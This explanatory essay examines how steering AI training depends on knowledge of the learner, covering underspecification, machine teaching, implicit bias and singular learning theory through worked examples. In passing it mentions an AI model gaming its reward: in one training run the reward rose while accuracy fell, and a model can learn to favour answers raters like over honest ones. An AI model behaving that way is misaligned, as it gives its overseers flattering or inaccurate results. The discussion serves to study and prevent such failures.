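# How much does steering an AI depend on knowing how it learns?

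## What training fixes and what the learner supplies

Most AI systems in use today are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a great many adjustable numbers called weights. Developers choose a network design (the architecture), starting values for the weights, a body of data and a measure of error called the loss. An algorithm, rather than a person, then changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that nothing in this process is hidden, since a researcher can record every weight and every step. But the parts interact in ways that are very hard to follow.

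Steering an AI system means getting it to behave as its developers want. Developers do this indirectly, by controlling the *training signal*, which consists of the examples, labels, rewards or comparisons they feed into training. The signal acts on the *learner*, which is the model in training together with its architecture, starting weights and training algorithm. Behaviour depends on both, so the same signal may produce different behaviour in a different learner. Researchers disagree about how much a developer has to know about the learner to steer it.

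### The stages of training

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots and AI agents, are trained in stages, starting with *pretraining*. The network receives vast amounts of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position outputs a probability for every possible next token. The loss is high wherever the network gave the actual next token a low probability. For each weight, the training algorithm, a form of gradient descent, computes which direction of change would lower the loss and moves the weight a little that way. The result is a *base model*, which continues any text plausibly. Its designers chose the text and the loss, but they did not choose how the network computes its predictions, and many different internal computations would predict well.

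Everything after that is *post-training*, which in one early case took far less computing. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) gives 3,640 petaflop/s-days for pretraining OpenAI's GPT-3, against 4.9 and 60 for the two main stages that turned it into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations a second.) Post-training thus starts from a network that has already learned a great deal in pretraining, and this base model is a large part of the learner.

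*Supervised fine-tuning* uses the same loss as pretraining but different data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting what a model trained on, explains that developers collect pairs of a prompt and a good response, and the model learns to predict the response token by token. The pairs specify what the model should write for those prompts, but how it generalizes to other kinds of prompts depends on the learner.

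*Preference optimisation* uses comparisons. People look at several answers to a prompt and rank them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a second network, the reward model, to predict these rankings. The language model then writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from a fixed reference model, which *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) includes in its account of the method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ the loss is

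−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ] )

where π(y) is the probability that the model gives to an answer, π₀(y) the probability that the reference model gives to it, β a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two terms counts. The model can lower the loss by making the preferred answer likelier or by making the rejected one rarer, and the formula is indifferent between them. A ranking is also silent about reasons: people may have liked an answer because it was correct, or because it was polite and long. And its effect can be narrow. Türkoğlu reports that InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, and that the advantage vanished when the prompt did not.

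The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a fixed program replaces the reward model. The program may run a unit test on the model's code or compare a number with the known answer. A widely used algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to one question and, as *WildTrace* (2026) explains, judges each by its reward relative to the others in the group. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and every answer in the group is wrong, then all the relative scores are zero and that question gives no update to the weights. This limits steering, because the reward can only strengthen something the learner already does occasionally. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's record of failed and repaired training runs, devotes whole chapters to training that stalls in this way.

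When training does work, the learner supplies most of the method. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero with rewards that checked only the final answer and the format, not how the model reasoned. Türkoğlu reports that its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Leaving the method to the learner can also go wrong. Verma describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

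### What the signal leaves open

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) treats fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO as variations on one technique. Each changes the data that the model effectively trains on, and affects the model's internal workings only through that data. Very often, many different internal workings would fit the data equally well, which is called *underspecification*. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. It defines a training procedure as underspecified if the procedure could return many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples of the same kind as the training data but not used in training.

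Underspecification is easy to confuse with bad data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink improved predictions on the training data, so one would expect every well-trained model to use it. With underspecification, nothing in the training data favors the bad solution, and two models trained by the same procedure may differ.

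The difference shows up *out-of-domain*, in kinds of situations that the training signal did not cover. Situations of the kinds it did cover are *in-domain*. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) notes that the gap exists by definition, because developers compute the loss only on in-domain examples.

When several solutions fit the training data, the learner's tendency to settle on some of them rather than others is its *inductive bias*. AISafety.info, a site with introductions to AI safety, gives the example of someone who records their energy level for a few days, joins the points with straight lines, and extends the outermost lines at either end. The curve is decent between the points, but beyond them it rises or falls forever, unlike a person's energy. No amount of further data would fix this, because the error comes from the straight-line rule.

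Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, contrasts rigid restrictions, which rule out some solutions, with *soft* biases, which favour some solutions without ruling any out. For example, suppose a curve is built from powers of x up to a very high order, with a penalty on each term that grows with its power. The curve can take almost any shape, but if the points lie on a straight line, the fit will be a straight line, because that matches the points with the smallest penalty. Wilson describes neural networks as having a soft bias towards simple solutions.

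Some of the bias comes from *optimisation dynamics*, the path that the weights take during training, including what the network learns first and how fast. Simon and colleagues report that, in simplified networks whose training can be solved exactly, the network learns the strongest patterns in the data first and the weaker ones in turn. Chance also plays a part through the *seed*, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as starting weights and data order. Developers pick the seed arbitrarily, and D'Amour and colleagues found that it can change what a model does out-of-domain.

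### One training case and two features

A model with two weights is enough to show all this. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The designer wants it to rely on the first feature, x₁, but x₂ is a proxy that happens to go along with x₁ in the training data. The only training case has input (1, 2) and target 1, and the loss is the squared error (w₁ + 2w₂ − 1)². *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses this same case. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fit it perfectly. These include (1, 0), which ignores the proxy, and (0, 0.5), which uses only the proxy.

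Suppose both weights start at zero and are trained by gradient descent. The gradient is 2(w₁ + 2w₂ − 1) times (1, 2), so each step moves the second weight twice as far as the first, because its feature is twice as large. The weights therefore stay in the ratio 1 to 2, and the only perfect fit with that ratio is (0.2, 0.4). If the learning rate, which scales the steps, is instead 100 times larger for the first weight, each step moves the weights in the ratio 100 to 2, and they converge to (100/104, 2/104), or about (0.96, 0.02).

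Both models output exactly 1 on the training case. They also agree on every held-out case in which the proxy is twice the intended feature, so no in-domain test can distinguish them. They disagree on the case (1, −2), where the intended feature is unchanged and the proxy's sign is flipped. The first model outputs 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and the second outputs about +0.92. If a positive output means "go ahead" and a negative one means "stop", the first model stops and the second goes ahead, even though both were trained on the same data with the same loss.

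The starting weights matter as well, and changing the base model roughly amounts to changing them. Gunasekar and colleagues show that plain gradient descent ends at the perfect fit nearest to where it began. If training begins at (0.8, 0), as if earlier training had already taught the model to use the intended feature, equal learning rates lead to (0.84, 0.08).

| Learner | Final weights | Output on (1, 2) | Output on (1, −2) |
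|---|---|---|---|
| Start at (0, 0), equal learning rates | (0.2, 0.4) | 1 | −0.6 |
| Start at (0, 0), first rate 100 times larger | (0.96, 0.02) | 1 | +0.92 |
| Start at (0.8, 0), equal learning rates | (0.84, 0.08) | 1 | +0.68 |

### Three kinds of knowledge

A designer may know only what trial and error reveals about this learner. They can train models with several learning rates, test each on (1, −2), and keep the one that does best. Simon and colleagues say that the field found its training methods largely in this way, and that theory still plays little part in daily practice.

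A more patient designer could record the output at several ratios of the first learning rate to the second. On (1, −2), the output is −0.6 when the rates are equal, 0 when the first is 4 times the second, 0.43 at 10 times, and 0.92 at 100 times. A smooth curve through these points gives a good forecast for 50 times, about 0.85. This is a *measured regularity*, a relation found by experiment that predicts training outcomes without explaining them. The best-known ones in AI are the scaling laws, by which the loss of a large network falls as a power law in computation, data and network size. Researchers at Google DeepMind fitted such laws to more than 400 models and concluded that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Their own model Chinchilla, a quarter the size of its predecessor Gopher and trained with the same computation on more text, scored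 67.6% on a broad knowledge test where Gopher scored 60.0%. An earlier set of fits had favored larger models, so such regularities can change when someone measures again. Nobody can yet derive the exponents reliably from first principles, according to Simon and colleagues. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that the laws forecast a model's loss but not its exact capabilities, which stay unknown until the model exists, and this limit matters more for steering.

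The third kind is a *theory of the mechanism*, and the two-weight model has one. *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (Amari, Ba and colleagues, 2020) gives the endpoint of training from zero as PXᵀ(XPXᵀ)⁻¹y, where X holds the training inputs, y the targets and P the learning rates. If the first rate is r times the second, the output on (1, −2) is (r − 4)/(r + 4), where 4 is the square of the proxy's size. The measured curve doesn't show how the output depends on the proxy's size. If the proxy in the training case is 3 instead of 2, and the test case is (1, −3), the old curve still gives 0 at r = 4, while the formula, with 9 in place of 4, gives the correct value of −0.38.

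This formula has a limited range because it assumes that the learning rates stay fixed. Gunasekar and colleagues study a variant in which each weight's rate is proportional to its current size, and there step size alone changes which perfect fit the training reaches. For realistic networks, only pieces of a theory exist. One concerns sharpness, a measure of how strongly the loss surface curves. In simple gradient descent, sharpness tends to rise during training and then hover near 2 divided by the learning rate. Researchers reported this pattern in 2021, and others explained the hovering a year later. Above that value, the steps overshoot, and the resulting oscillation pushes the weights towards flatter ground. The initial rise still has no quantitative explanation for realistic networks. Simon and colleagues expect such pieces to grow into a mechanics of learning, much as Kepler's laws came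 before the physics that explained them.

### Forecasting or correcting

What a developer needs to know also depends on how they steer. In *open-loop steering*, the developer sets the training in advance, based on a forecast of what it will produce, much as a heating timer follows a preset schedule. In *closed-loop steering*, the developer trains a model, tests it, corrects the data or the reward, and trains again, much as a thermostat measures the room and adjusts the heating.

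For the two-weight model, open-loop steering requires the formula, or at least the curve, while closed-loop steering requires neither. The designer tries the input (1, −2), gets an output of −0.6, and adds that case to the training data with target 1. Only the weights (1, 0) fit both cases, so any learner that reaches a perfect fit will end there, whatever its starting weights or learning rates. But the designer had to think of a case in which the proxy changes sign and know the right answer.

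Verma's book is largely a manual of closed-loop steering that gives a first check for each symptom. For example, if the reward goes up while the test score goes down, the first check is to look at the components of the reward. The book also shows how much this steering depends on the tests. When Verma increased the number of test samples from 36 to 500, the ranking of the models changed.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues doubt that this way of working will be enough for powerful AI. They point out that tinkerers built the first steam engines, but that a theory of heat became necessary for safety once engineers pushed the engines to extreme pressures. They also note the reply that machine learning reached its present abilities with essentially no theory of how models generalise. The two sides may be thinking of different tasks, such as picking the better of two finished models and vouching for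 a model's behaviour in a situation that nobody could test. We therefore need to ask which of the three kinds of knowledge each method of steering a model requires, and for what purpose, from the choice of data and rewards to fine-tuning and the safety methods built on top.

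## What a teacher gains from knowing the learner

The designer of the two-weight model knew which weights would be right and looked for a way to make training produce them. *Machine teaching* is the formal study of this problem. Machine learning starts from a training set and looks for a good model, whereas machine teaching starts from the target and looks for a training set that leads a given learner to it. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, write it as an optimisation problem. The teacher chooses the training set D that minimises

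Risk(θ̂) + c · Cost(D), where θ̂ = Learn(D)

Here θ̂ is the model that the learner produces from D. The risk measures how far this model is from the target, or how many errors it makes on a test. The cost is usually the number of examples, and the constant c sets how much extra error the teacher will accept to use one fewer example. The function Learn includes everything about the learner that affects the result, such as its architecture and starting weights. A teacher who doesn't know the learner therefore can't fully write down the problem or solve it.

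A teacher who already has the target model may still need to teach it, because people often can't copy what they know into the learner. Zhu and colleagues mention a geologist who can classify rocks but can pass the skill on only by showing samples, and an attacker who shifts a spam filter's threshold by sending it specially designed emails. They also mention someone who knows exactly which information to extract from web pages but could never write down the parameters of a model that does it. Developers of AI systems are mostly in this last position.

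### Two examples or a hundred

A *hypothesis* is a rule that the learner might settle on, and the learner's *hypothesis class* is the set of all such rules. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) introduced the *teaching dimension*, the smallest number of examples needed to leave the target as the only hypothesis in the class that fits them. It depends on the class but not on how the learner chooses among hypotheses that fit.

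Suppose a learner has to label numbers between 0 and 1, and the right answer is "no" below 0.5 and "yes" from 0.5 upwards. The learner considers only rules that switch from "no" to "yes" at a single threshold. The teacher shows it 0.2 labelled "no" and 0.8 labelled "yes", so any threshold between the two fits. A learner that picks the midpoint gets 0.5 exactly, but one that picks the lowest threshold that fits ends up just above 0.2 and mislabels everything from there to 0.5.

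A teacher who doesn't know the learner can show 0.495 and 0.505 instead. Every threshold that fits these examples is within 0.005 of the target, so how the learner chooses among them hardly matters. (*The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) points out that no finite number of examples can narrow the range to exactly 0.5.) Knowing the learner would save at most two examples here, since the lowest-threshold learner needs only the one at 0.495 and the midpoint learner would start at 0.5 with none.

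Zhu and colleagues use the task of learning a threshold to compare teaching with random sampling and binary search. With n random examples, neighboring examples lie about 1/n apart, so the gap around the target closes slowly. In binary search, the learner requests the label at the middle of the remaining range, and each answer halves the range. A teacher puts one example on each side of the target.

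| Source of the examples | Error of 0.01 | Error of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | about 100 | about 1,000 |
| Binary search | about 7 | about 10 |
| Teaching | 2 | 2 |

Almost all of the teacher's advantage in this table comes from knowing the target, because the same two examples work for any learner that picks a threshold consistent with them.

How the learner chooses among possible boundaries matters more as the number of dimensions grows. A support vector machine separates two groups of points with the flat boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest points. Two examples are enough to teach it any such boundary, in any number of dimensions, if they are placed so that the boundary cuts the line between them in half at a right angle. A learner that might pick any separating boundary could pick a tilted one between the same two points. Its teacher would have to make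 up for not knowing which one it will pick by placing close pairs of examples at several spots along the boundary, and would need more pairs as the number of dimensions grows.

### When the class is unknown

A learner might instead consider intervals, labeling everything between two endpoints "yes". The examples at 0.495 and 0.505 also fit the interval from 0.5 to 0.51, which gets almost half of all inputs wrong. Moving the two examples closer together doesn't help. Adding a third example at 1, labeled "yes", does help, but a teacher who expected thresholds would have no reason to include it. Teaching an interval that stops short of both ends of the range takes four examples, one on either side of each endpoint. Course notes from Columbia University, *teaching dimension*, give the number for boxes in d dimensions as 2(d + 1).

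A teacher who doesn't know how the learner works may need far more than one extra example. Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019) proved in *Teaching a black-box learner* that a teacher who knows neither the learner's hypothesis class nor its representation of the inputs, and who doesn't interact with it, can do no better than random examples. In one of their constructions, the learner applies a threshold to a single feature, and the teacher doesn't know which one. With three features, the inputs are (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3), (2, 3, 1) and their negatives. The right answer is "yes" for the positive points and "no" for the negative ones. A learner that uses the second feature needs only two examples, (2, 1, 3) and its negative, because they lie closest to the boundary. If the teacher leaves out (2, 1, 3), this learner can put its threshold at 1.5, fit all the other examples and get that point wrong.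 The same is true of the other features and their closest points, so the only training set that works for every possible learner contains all six inputs. With a thousand features it would contain all 2,000, although each learner alone needs two.

More data can make up for not knowing how the learner chooses within a known class, but a teacher who doesn't know the class would have to label practically everything to compensate.

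### Teaching with a wrong picture of the learner

A teacher with a mistaken model of the learner can do worse than one with no model. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with ridge regression, which fits a slope to data but shrinks it towards zero. From one example (x, y), it learns the slope xy/(x² + λ), where λ is the strength of the shrinkage. A teacher who wants a slope of 1 and believes that λ is 1 will show the point (1, 2), which is off the true line to offset the shrinkage. If λ is really 2, the learner ends up with a slope of 2/3. A point on the true line but further from zero is much safer, because the result depends less on λ. The point (10, 10) gives a slope of 0.99 if λ is 1 and 0.98 if it is 2.

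*Interactive Optimal Teaching with Unknown Learners* (2018) studies a learner that averages its prior guess with the examples it sees. Suppose the target is a monthly rent of $1,000, the teacher believes the learner's prior guess is $600, and the guess counts as much as one example. A single example of $1,400 would then bring the average to $1,000. But if the learner started at $800, its average is now $1,100, and the teacher, believing the learner has reached the target, shows only examples of $1,000 from then on. The error after n examples is 200/(n + 1) dollars, so it takes 19 examples to reduce it to $10. In a simulation of such mismatches, a teacher who kept checking the learner's estimate needed 4 examples to reach the error that a teacher who didn't check reached after 20. The paper also reports a study in which 62 engineering students guessed rents in unnamed cities. Teaching from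 a fixed model of the student did little better than random examples, and teaching that responded to each new guess did clearly better than both.

Misjudging how fast a learner updates can do more harm than misjudging what it believes at the start. In *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020) analyse a learner that keeps a score for every hypothesis and multiplies it by 1 − η whenever an example contradicts the hypothesis. If the teacher's estimates of the starting scores are within 20% of the truth, the learner's error is at most 1.5 times what the teacher intended. But however slightly the teacher misjudges η, which acts as a learning rate, there are problems on which the learner ends up wrong at least half the time. A teacher who assumes that η is 0.9 expects two contradictions to cut a wrong hypothesis to 1%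 of its score, but if η is 0.1, the hypothesis keeps 81%. In the experiments, teaching failed mainly because the teacher stopped too early. Devidze and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the learner's actual progress to decide when to stop, which is closed-loop steering.

### What queries can recover

Feedback is useful only to a teacher who doesn't fully know the learner. *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (2018) notes that if the learner is deterministic and the teacher knows its algorithm and starting point, watching it learn adds nothing, because the teacher could have computed every step beforehand.

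*Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017) studies a teacher with full knowledge of a learner trained by gradient descent. At each step, the teacher picks the example whose update brings the learner's weights closest to the target. Under suitable conditions the error shrinks exponentially, so each halving takes roughly the same number of examples.

*Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2018) removes some of this knowledge. The teacher still knows the learner's loss and algorithm, but it can't see the learner's weights, and the learner represents each input by different features from the teacher's. The teacher can only give the learner test inputs and read the outputs. If the learner is linear and returns a number, the teacher can solve for the weights exactly from d test inputs, where d is the number of features the teacher uses. It can find the learning rate from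 another 2d + 1 samples. Teaching is then exponentially fast again, under some conditions on how the two sets of features relate. If the learner returns only "yes" or "no", the teacher must know the overall size of the weights, the number of queries grows roughly with d², and the teacher can recover the weights only approximately. If the teacher must also pick its examples from a fixed pool, exponential speed is no longer guaranteed. In a test on telling handwritten 7s from 9s, with 24 features, a teacher that received only yes-or-no answers performed about as well as one with full knowledge, though it fell behind in later steps.

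Liu and colleagues' teacher knows the learner's mechanism except for some of its values. The interactive teacher in *Teaching a black-box learner* has no model of the mechanism and assumes only that the learner always returns a hypothesis that fits the examples so far, that the learner's hypothesis class contains the target, and that the class is no larger than some known size. In each round, the teacher tests the current hypothesis on every input and increases the weight of those it gets wrong, so inputs that the learner has repeatedly gotten wrong are the most likely to become teaching examples. For 1,000 inputs and a class that consists of thresholds, unknown to the teacher, the guarantee is at most 211 examples on average, allowing a 10% chance of failure, while a teacher who knew the class would need 2.

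Checking the learner is the greater burden. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that if the class is unknown, the teacher must either test or teach every input, since the learner's hypothesis might be wrong on just that one. The teacher therefore needs the right answer for every input. With those answers, the method can make a training set much smaller. On one artificial dataset of 4,000 points, 19 examples chosen in five rounds had the same effect on a support vector machine as the whole set. The reduction was smaller on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, where it took 4,445 examples to get within one percentage point of the accuracy from full training.

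Partial knowledge of how a learner behaves reduces the number of examples a teacher needs. In *Teaching with Limited Information on the Learner's Behaviour*, Cicalese, Filho and colleagues (2020) proved better bounds for learners that move to a hypothesis close to their current one, and for learners that choose at random among the hypotheses that fit the examples. They also studied the case where the hypothesis class may not contain the target, so the teacher can aim only for the best available approximation.

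Teaching with few examples can still take a lot of work, however. In *Time-Constrained Learning*, Filho, Laber and colleagues (2022) gave several teachers the same amount of time, and the black-box method did worse than random sampling. Their own method roughly doubles the training set each round. It takes a fifth of the new examples from the learner's current mistakes and chooses the rest at random. The random examples keep the training data close to the data the model will be used on. The method uses no other information about the learner, yet it consistently beat both alternatives across 20 datasets and five kinds of learner, none of them a neural network.

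### Large neural networks

Most of these guarantees don't carry over to large networks. Recovering a learner's weights from d queries requires the learner to be linear. Testing every input is impossible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens, and nobody has the right answers for them all. Zhu and colleagues note that even simple cases of the optimisation problem are NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known for solving them. According to *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, finding the best training set is especially difficult when no formula gives the trained model directly. For a neural network, the direct way to evaluate Learn(D) is to train on D, so comparing candidate sets of text for a language model requires a training run for each.

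The flexibility of large networks causes a deeper problem. In another construction by Dasgupta and colleagues, the target rule answers "no" to every input, but the class also contains, for each input, a rule that answers "yes" to that input and "no" to all others. If the teacher leaves out any input, the rule that answers "yes" to it still fits the labels. A large network can represent such an exception at almost any input, so knowing its hypothesis class helps the teacher very little, and by the standard of the teaching dimension the teacher would have to label every input.

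Developers train large networks successfully on a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so something other than the hypothesis class must be narrowing the choice. Zhu and colleagues describe versions of the teaching dimension in which teacher and learner share an order of preference over hypotheses, so the examples need to rule out only the hypotheses ranked above the target. A learner that prefers the rule without exceptions reaches the target with no examples, while one that prefers the exceptions needs every input. When a learner is this flexible, knowing its inductive bias saves more data than knowing anything else about it.

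## Theories of which solution training prefers

Several theories of a learner's inductive bias trace it to different parts of the learner, and each gives exact answers only for a simplified kind of training.

### Smallest weights and widest margins

Gradient descent takes a linear model to the perfect fit nearest its starting point, because each step moves the weights only in directions that the training inputs span. Training from zero therefore ends at the *minimum-norm* solution, the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. In the two-weight model, training reaches (0.2, 0.4), where the sum is 0.2, compared with 0.25 for (0, 0.5) and 1 for (1, 0). Researchers call this effect *implicit regularisation* because the loss contains no penalty on large weights.

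In classification, if a flat boundary can separate the two classes, the usual loss never reaches zero. The weights keep growing without limit, and only their direction converges. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, credit Soudry and colleagues with proving in 2018 that it converges to the direction that gives the maximum-margin boundary, the one a support vector machine picks.

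Both results cover only linear models. Arora and colleagues argued in 2019 that explicit penalties alone can't capture the bias of gradient descent in deeper networks.

### Simple functions take up more room

Another account is based on the architecture rather than training. It concerns which function a network computes when all its weights are set at random. For example, suppose a single neuron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero and "no" otherwise. Both weights are drawn independently from the same bell curve around zero. The output for (0, 0) is always "no", which leaves eight possible rules for the other three inputs. A quarter of all weight settings give "no" for every input, and another quarter give "yes" whenever at least one input is 1. Four other rules each result from an eighth of the settings. No setting gives "yes only if both are 1" or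 "yes if exactly one is 1".

In larger networks, the share of weight settings that produce a given function varies by orders of magnitude, and functions with short descriptions tend to have the largest shares. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that this *simplicity bias* follows from general properties of the map from weights to functions. The map must be nonlinear and easy to describe, and many weight settings must give the same function. It must also not scramble its inputs as a pseudorandom number generator does, and researchers understand this condition least.

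The shares describe untrained networks. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) points out that the shares are informative about training only to the extent that gradient descent approximates Bayesian inference with them as its starting probabilities. There is some evidence that it does. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes work in which estimates based on random weights correlated well with how often gradient descent found each function.

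If the architecture supplies most of the bias, then drawing random weights until some setting fits the data should work about as well as gradient descent. Peleg and Hein found in 2024 that it did worse, but they could use at most 32 training examples. Yang and colleagues, using much more data, found that the typical network with a low training loss often did as well as or better than one trained by gradient descent. Pakman and colleagues tested whether the amount of data explains the disagreement. They used small image classifiers in which every weight is either +1 or −1, and ran a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and avoids combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. They used the record of visits to estimate how many weight settings have each combination. They found the following test accuracies for handwritten digits and a network of about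 76,000 weights.

| Training images | Typical network that fits them all | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap shrank with more data in most of the comparisons, though in a deeper network it rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. So both sides of the dispute seem partly right, with gradient descent contributing a great deal when data are scarce and the architecture accounting for more of the result as data accumulate. Some of the estimates took over three weeks of computing, so the method is far too slow for language models.

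A preference for simple solutions helps only if the intended solution is the simple one. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) trained networks on data in which several features each predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling all the complex features left the classification perfect, while scrambling the simplest one reduced it to chance. Across several architectures and training algorithms, the networks had ignored every feature except the simplest.

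### What a network learns first

The order of learning can explain why the two-weight model relies on both features, whereas those networks relied on only one. In a network with several layers, weights multiply one another, so larger connections grow faster. We can approximate this simply in the two-weight model by making each weight the square of an adjustable number. Each weight then grows at a rate proportional to both its current size and its feature.

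Suppose both weights start at 0.001. By the time the first has grown 22-fold, the second has grown about 489-fold, because its feature is twice as large. The weights are then about (0.02, 0.49), the error is gone, and training stops. The proxy's weight grew so fast that it removed the error before the intended feature's weight could grow much. If both weights start at 0.1 instead, training ends at (0.2, 0.4), as in the linear model. How much the stronger feature dominates therefore depends on how small the initial weights are, which few people would think of as a way to steer a model.

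Experiments show a similar order in real networks. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite studies in which small language models first learned which word tends to follow which, then longer phrases, and only later how to continue a sequence from earlier in the text or match nested brackets. The theory predicts that a model relies on strong patterns early in training, and that it may never rely as much on a weaker pattern if a stronger one already serves the same purpose. In a linear network, researchers can compute a pattern's strength from the data before training. Nobody has a comparable number for "give honest answers" and "give answers that raters like", so the theory can't predict which of these a language model would learn first.

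### Singular learning theory

*Singular learning theory*, a framework that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, puts a number on simplicity. It describes Bayesian learning instead of gradient descent. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which spreads probability over all weight settings. After n training samples, it multiplies the probability of each setting by exp(−n × loss) and rescales the result so that it sums to one. The sum over a region of similar solutions, before rescaling, is called Z. Under some technical conditions,

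−log Z ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the loss of the best setting in the region and log is the natural logarithm. The terms left out grow more slowly than log n. The lower −log Z is, the more probability the region gets.

The number λ is the *local learning coefficient*. It measures how quickly the volume of settings with a loss within ε of the best shrinks as ε approaches zero. That volume shrinks roughly as ε to the power λ. If the loss rises as w² when a weight moves a distance w from its best value, then the settings with a loss within ε of the best lie within √ε of that value. Their volume shrinks as ε to the power ½, so this direction adds ½ to λ. A direction along which the loss rises as w⁴ adds ¼, and one along which it doesn't change adds nothing. With n samples, the factor exp(−n × loss) leaves appreciable probability only on settings with a loss within about 1/n of the best. Their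 volume is roughly n to the power −λ, and minus the logarithm of that is the λ log n in the formula.

A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that many nearby settings do almost as well. But λ doesn't always distinguish between solutions. In the two-weight model, λ is ½ at every perfect fit, because only one of the two directions changes the loss. The two main terms are therefore the same for the intended feature and the proxy, although the linear theory predicts exact weights.

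Now compare a simple solution with a more complex one that fits better. Subtracting one formula from the other gives the log-odds in favour of the simple solution:

Δλ · log n − ΔL · n

Here Δλ is the complex solution's coefficient minus the simple solution's, and ΔL is the simple solution's loss minus the complex solution's. The simple solution is preferred as long as n / log n < Δλ / ΔL. If ΔL is 0.001 and Δλ is 5, then Δλ / ΔL is 5,000, and the simple solution is preferred up to about 54,500 samples.

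| Samples | Penalty for worse fit, 0.001 × n | Advantage of simplicity, 5 × log n | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 34.5 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 10 | 46.1 | Simple |
| 54,500 | 54.5 | 54.5 | Neither |
| 100,000 | 100 | 57.6 | Complex |

If the loss gap were ten times smaller, the simple solution would stay ahead until about 671,000 samples, and with no gap it would always win. In underspecification the competing solutions fit equally well, but here the simple solution can win despite a worse fit. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, who hold that alignment requires a theory of this kind, point out that the intended behaviour could fit the training signal best and still lose to a shortcut that fits slightly worse.

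Gradient descent, however, follows one path from one starting point and doesn't compare regions of weights. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) acknowledges that treating gradient descent as Bayesian leaves a gap, and proposes to derive predictions from the Bayesian case and test them on ordinary networks. Carroll and colleagues ran one such test on small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Training first approached a general solution with a lower estimated λ, then moved to one with a higher λ that memorised the data. More training steps thus had a similar effect to more samples in the formula.

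Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used the theory for steering. In a language model with 3 million weights, they estimated how a small increase in the share of each kind of text would affect different parts of the model. They inverted this relation to find which text to emphasise for a desired change. The mechanism that continues repeated sequences formed sooner when they gave the chosen tokens more weight, and formed later or not at all when they gave them less. In a second experiment, networks judged strings of brackets, and two methods could answer all the training data correctly. One method checks that the brackets nest properly, and the other checks only that there are equally many of each kind, so they disagree on ")(". Wang and Murfet changed the mix of training strings to raise the λ of the unwanted method, and the share of networks that used each method shifted. They still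 call the link between gradient descent and the Bayesian formula a hypothesis.

λ is hard to measure in large models. Researchers usually estimate it by nudging a trained model's weights at random and recording how much the loss rises on average. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that such estimates can distinguish models of different complexity whose training losses are similar. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) examined the method on Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights and 154 saved snapshots from its training. With standard settings, the nudges moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When the settings were tight enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the prior. Published values for large models may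 therefore not describe the solution that training found.

Ji and colleagues used smaller, controlled interventions to test whether the geometry tracks the model's behavior. They removed components of Pythia-1B and observed the effect on its predictions to find which ones help it match brackets. They also measured how sensitive the predictions were to each component's weights. Between training snapshots, changes in this sensitivity and changes in the effect of removing the component had a median rank correlation of 0.51. Most of that correlation came from a trend common to the whole model, so sensitivity is only a weak guide to which component is acquiring the skill.

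### How one answer moves the others

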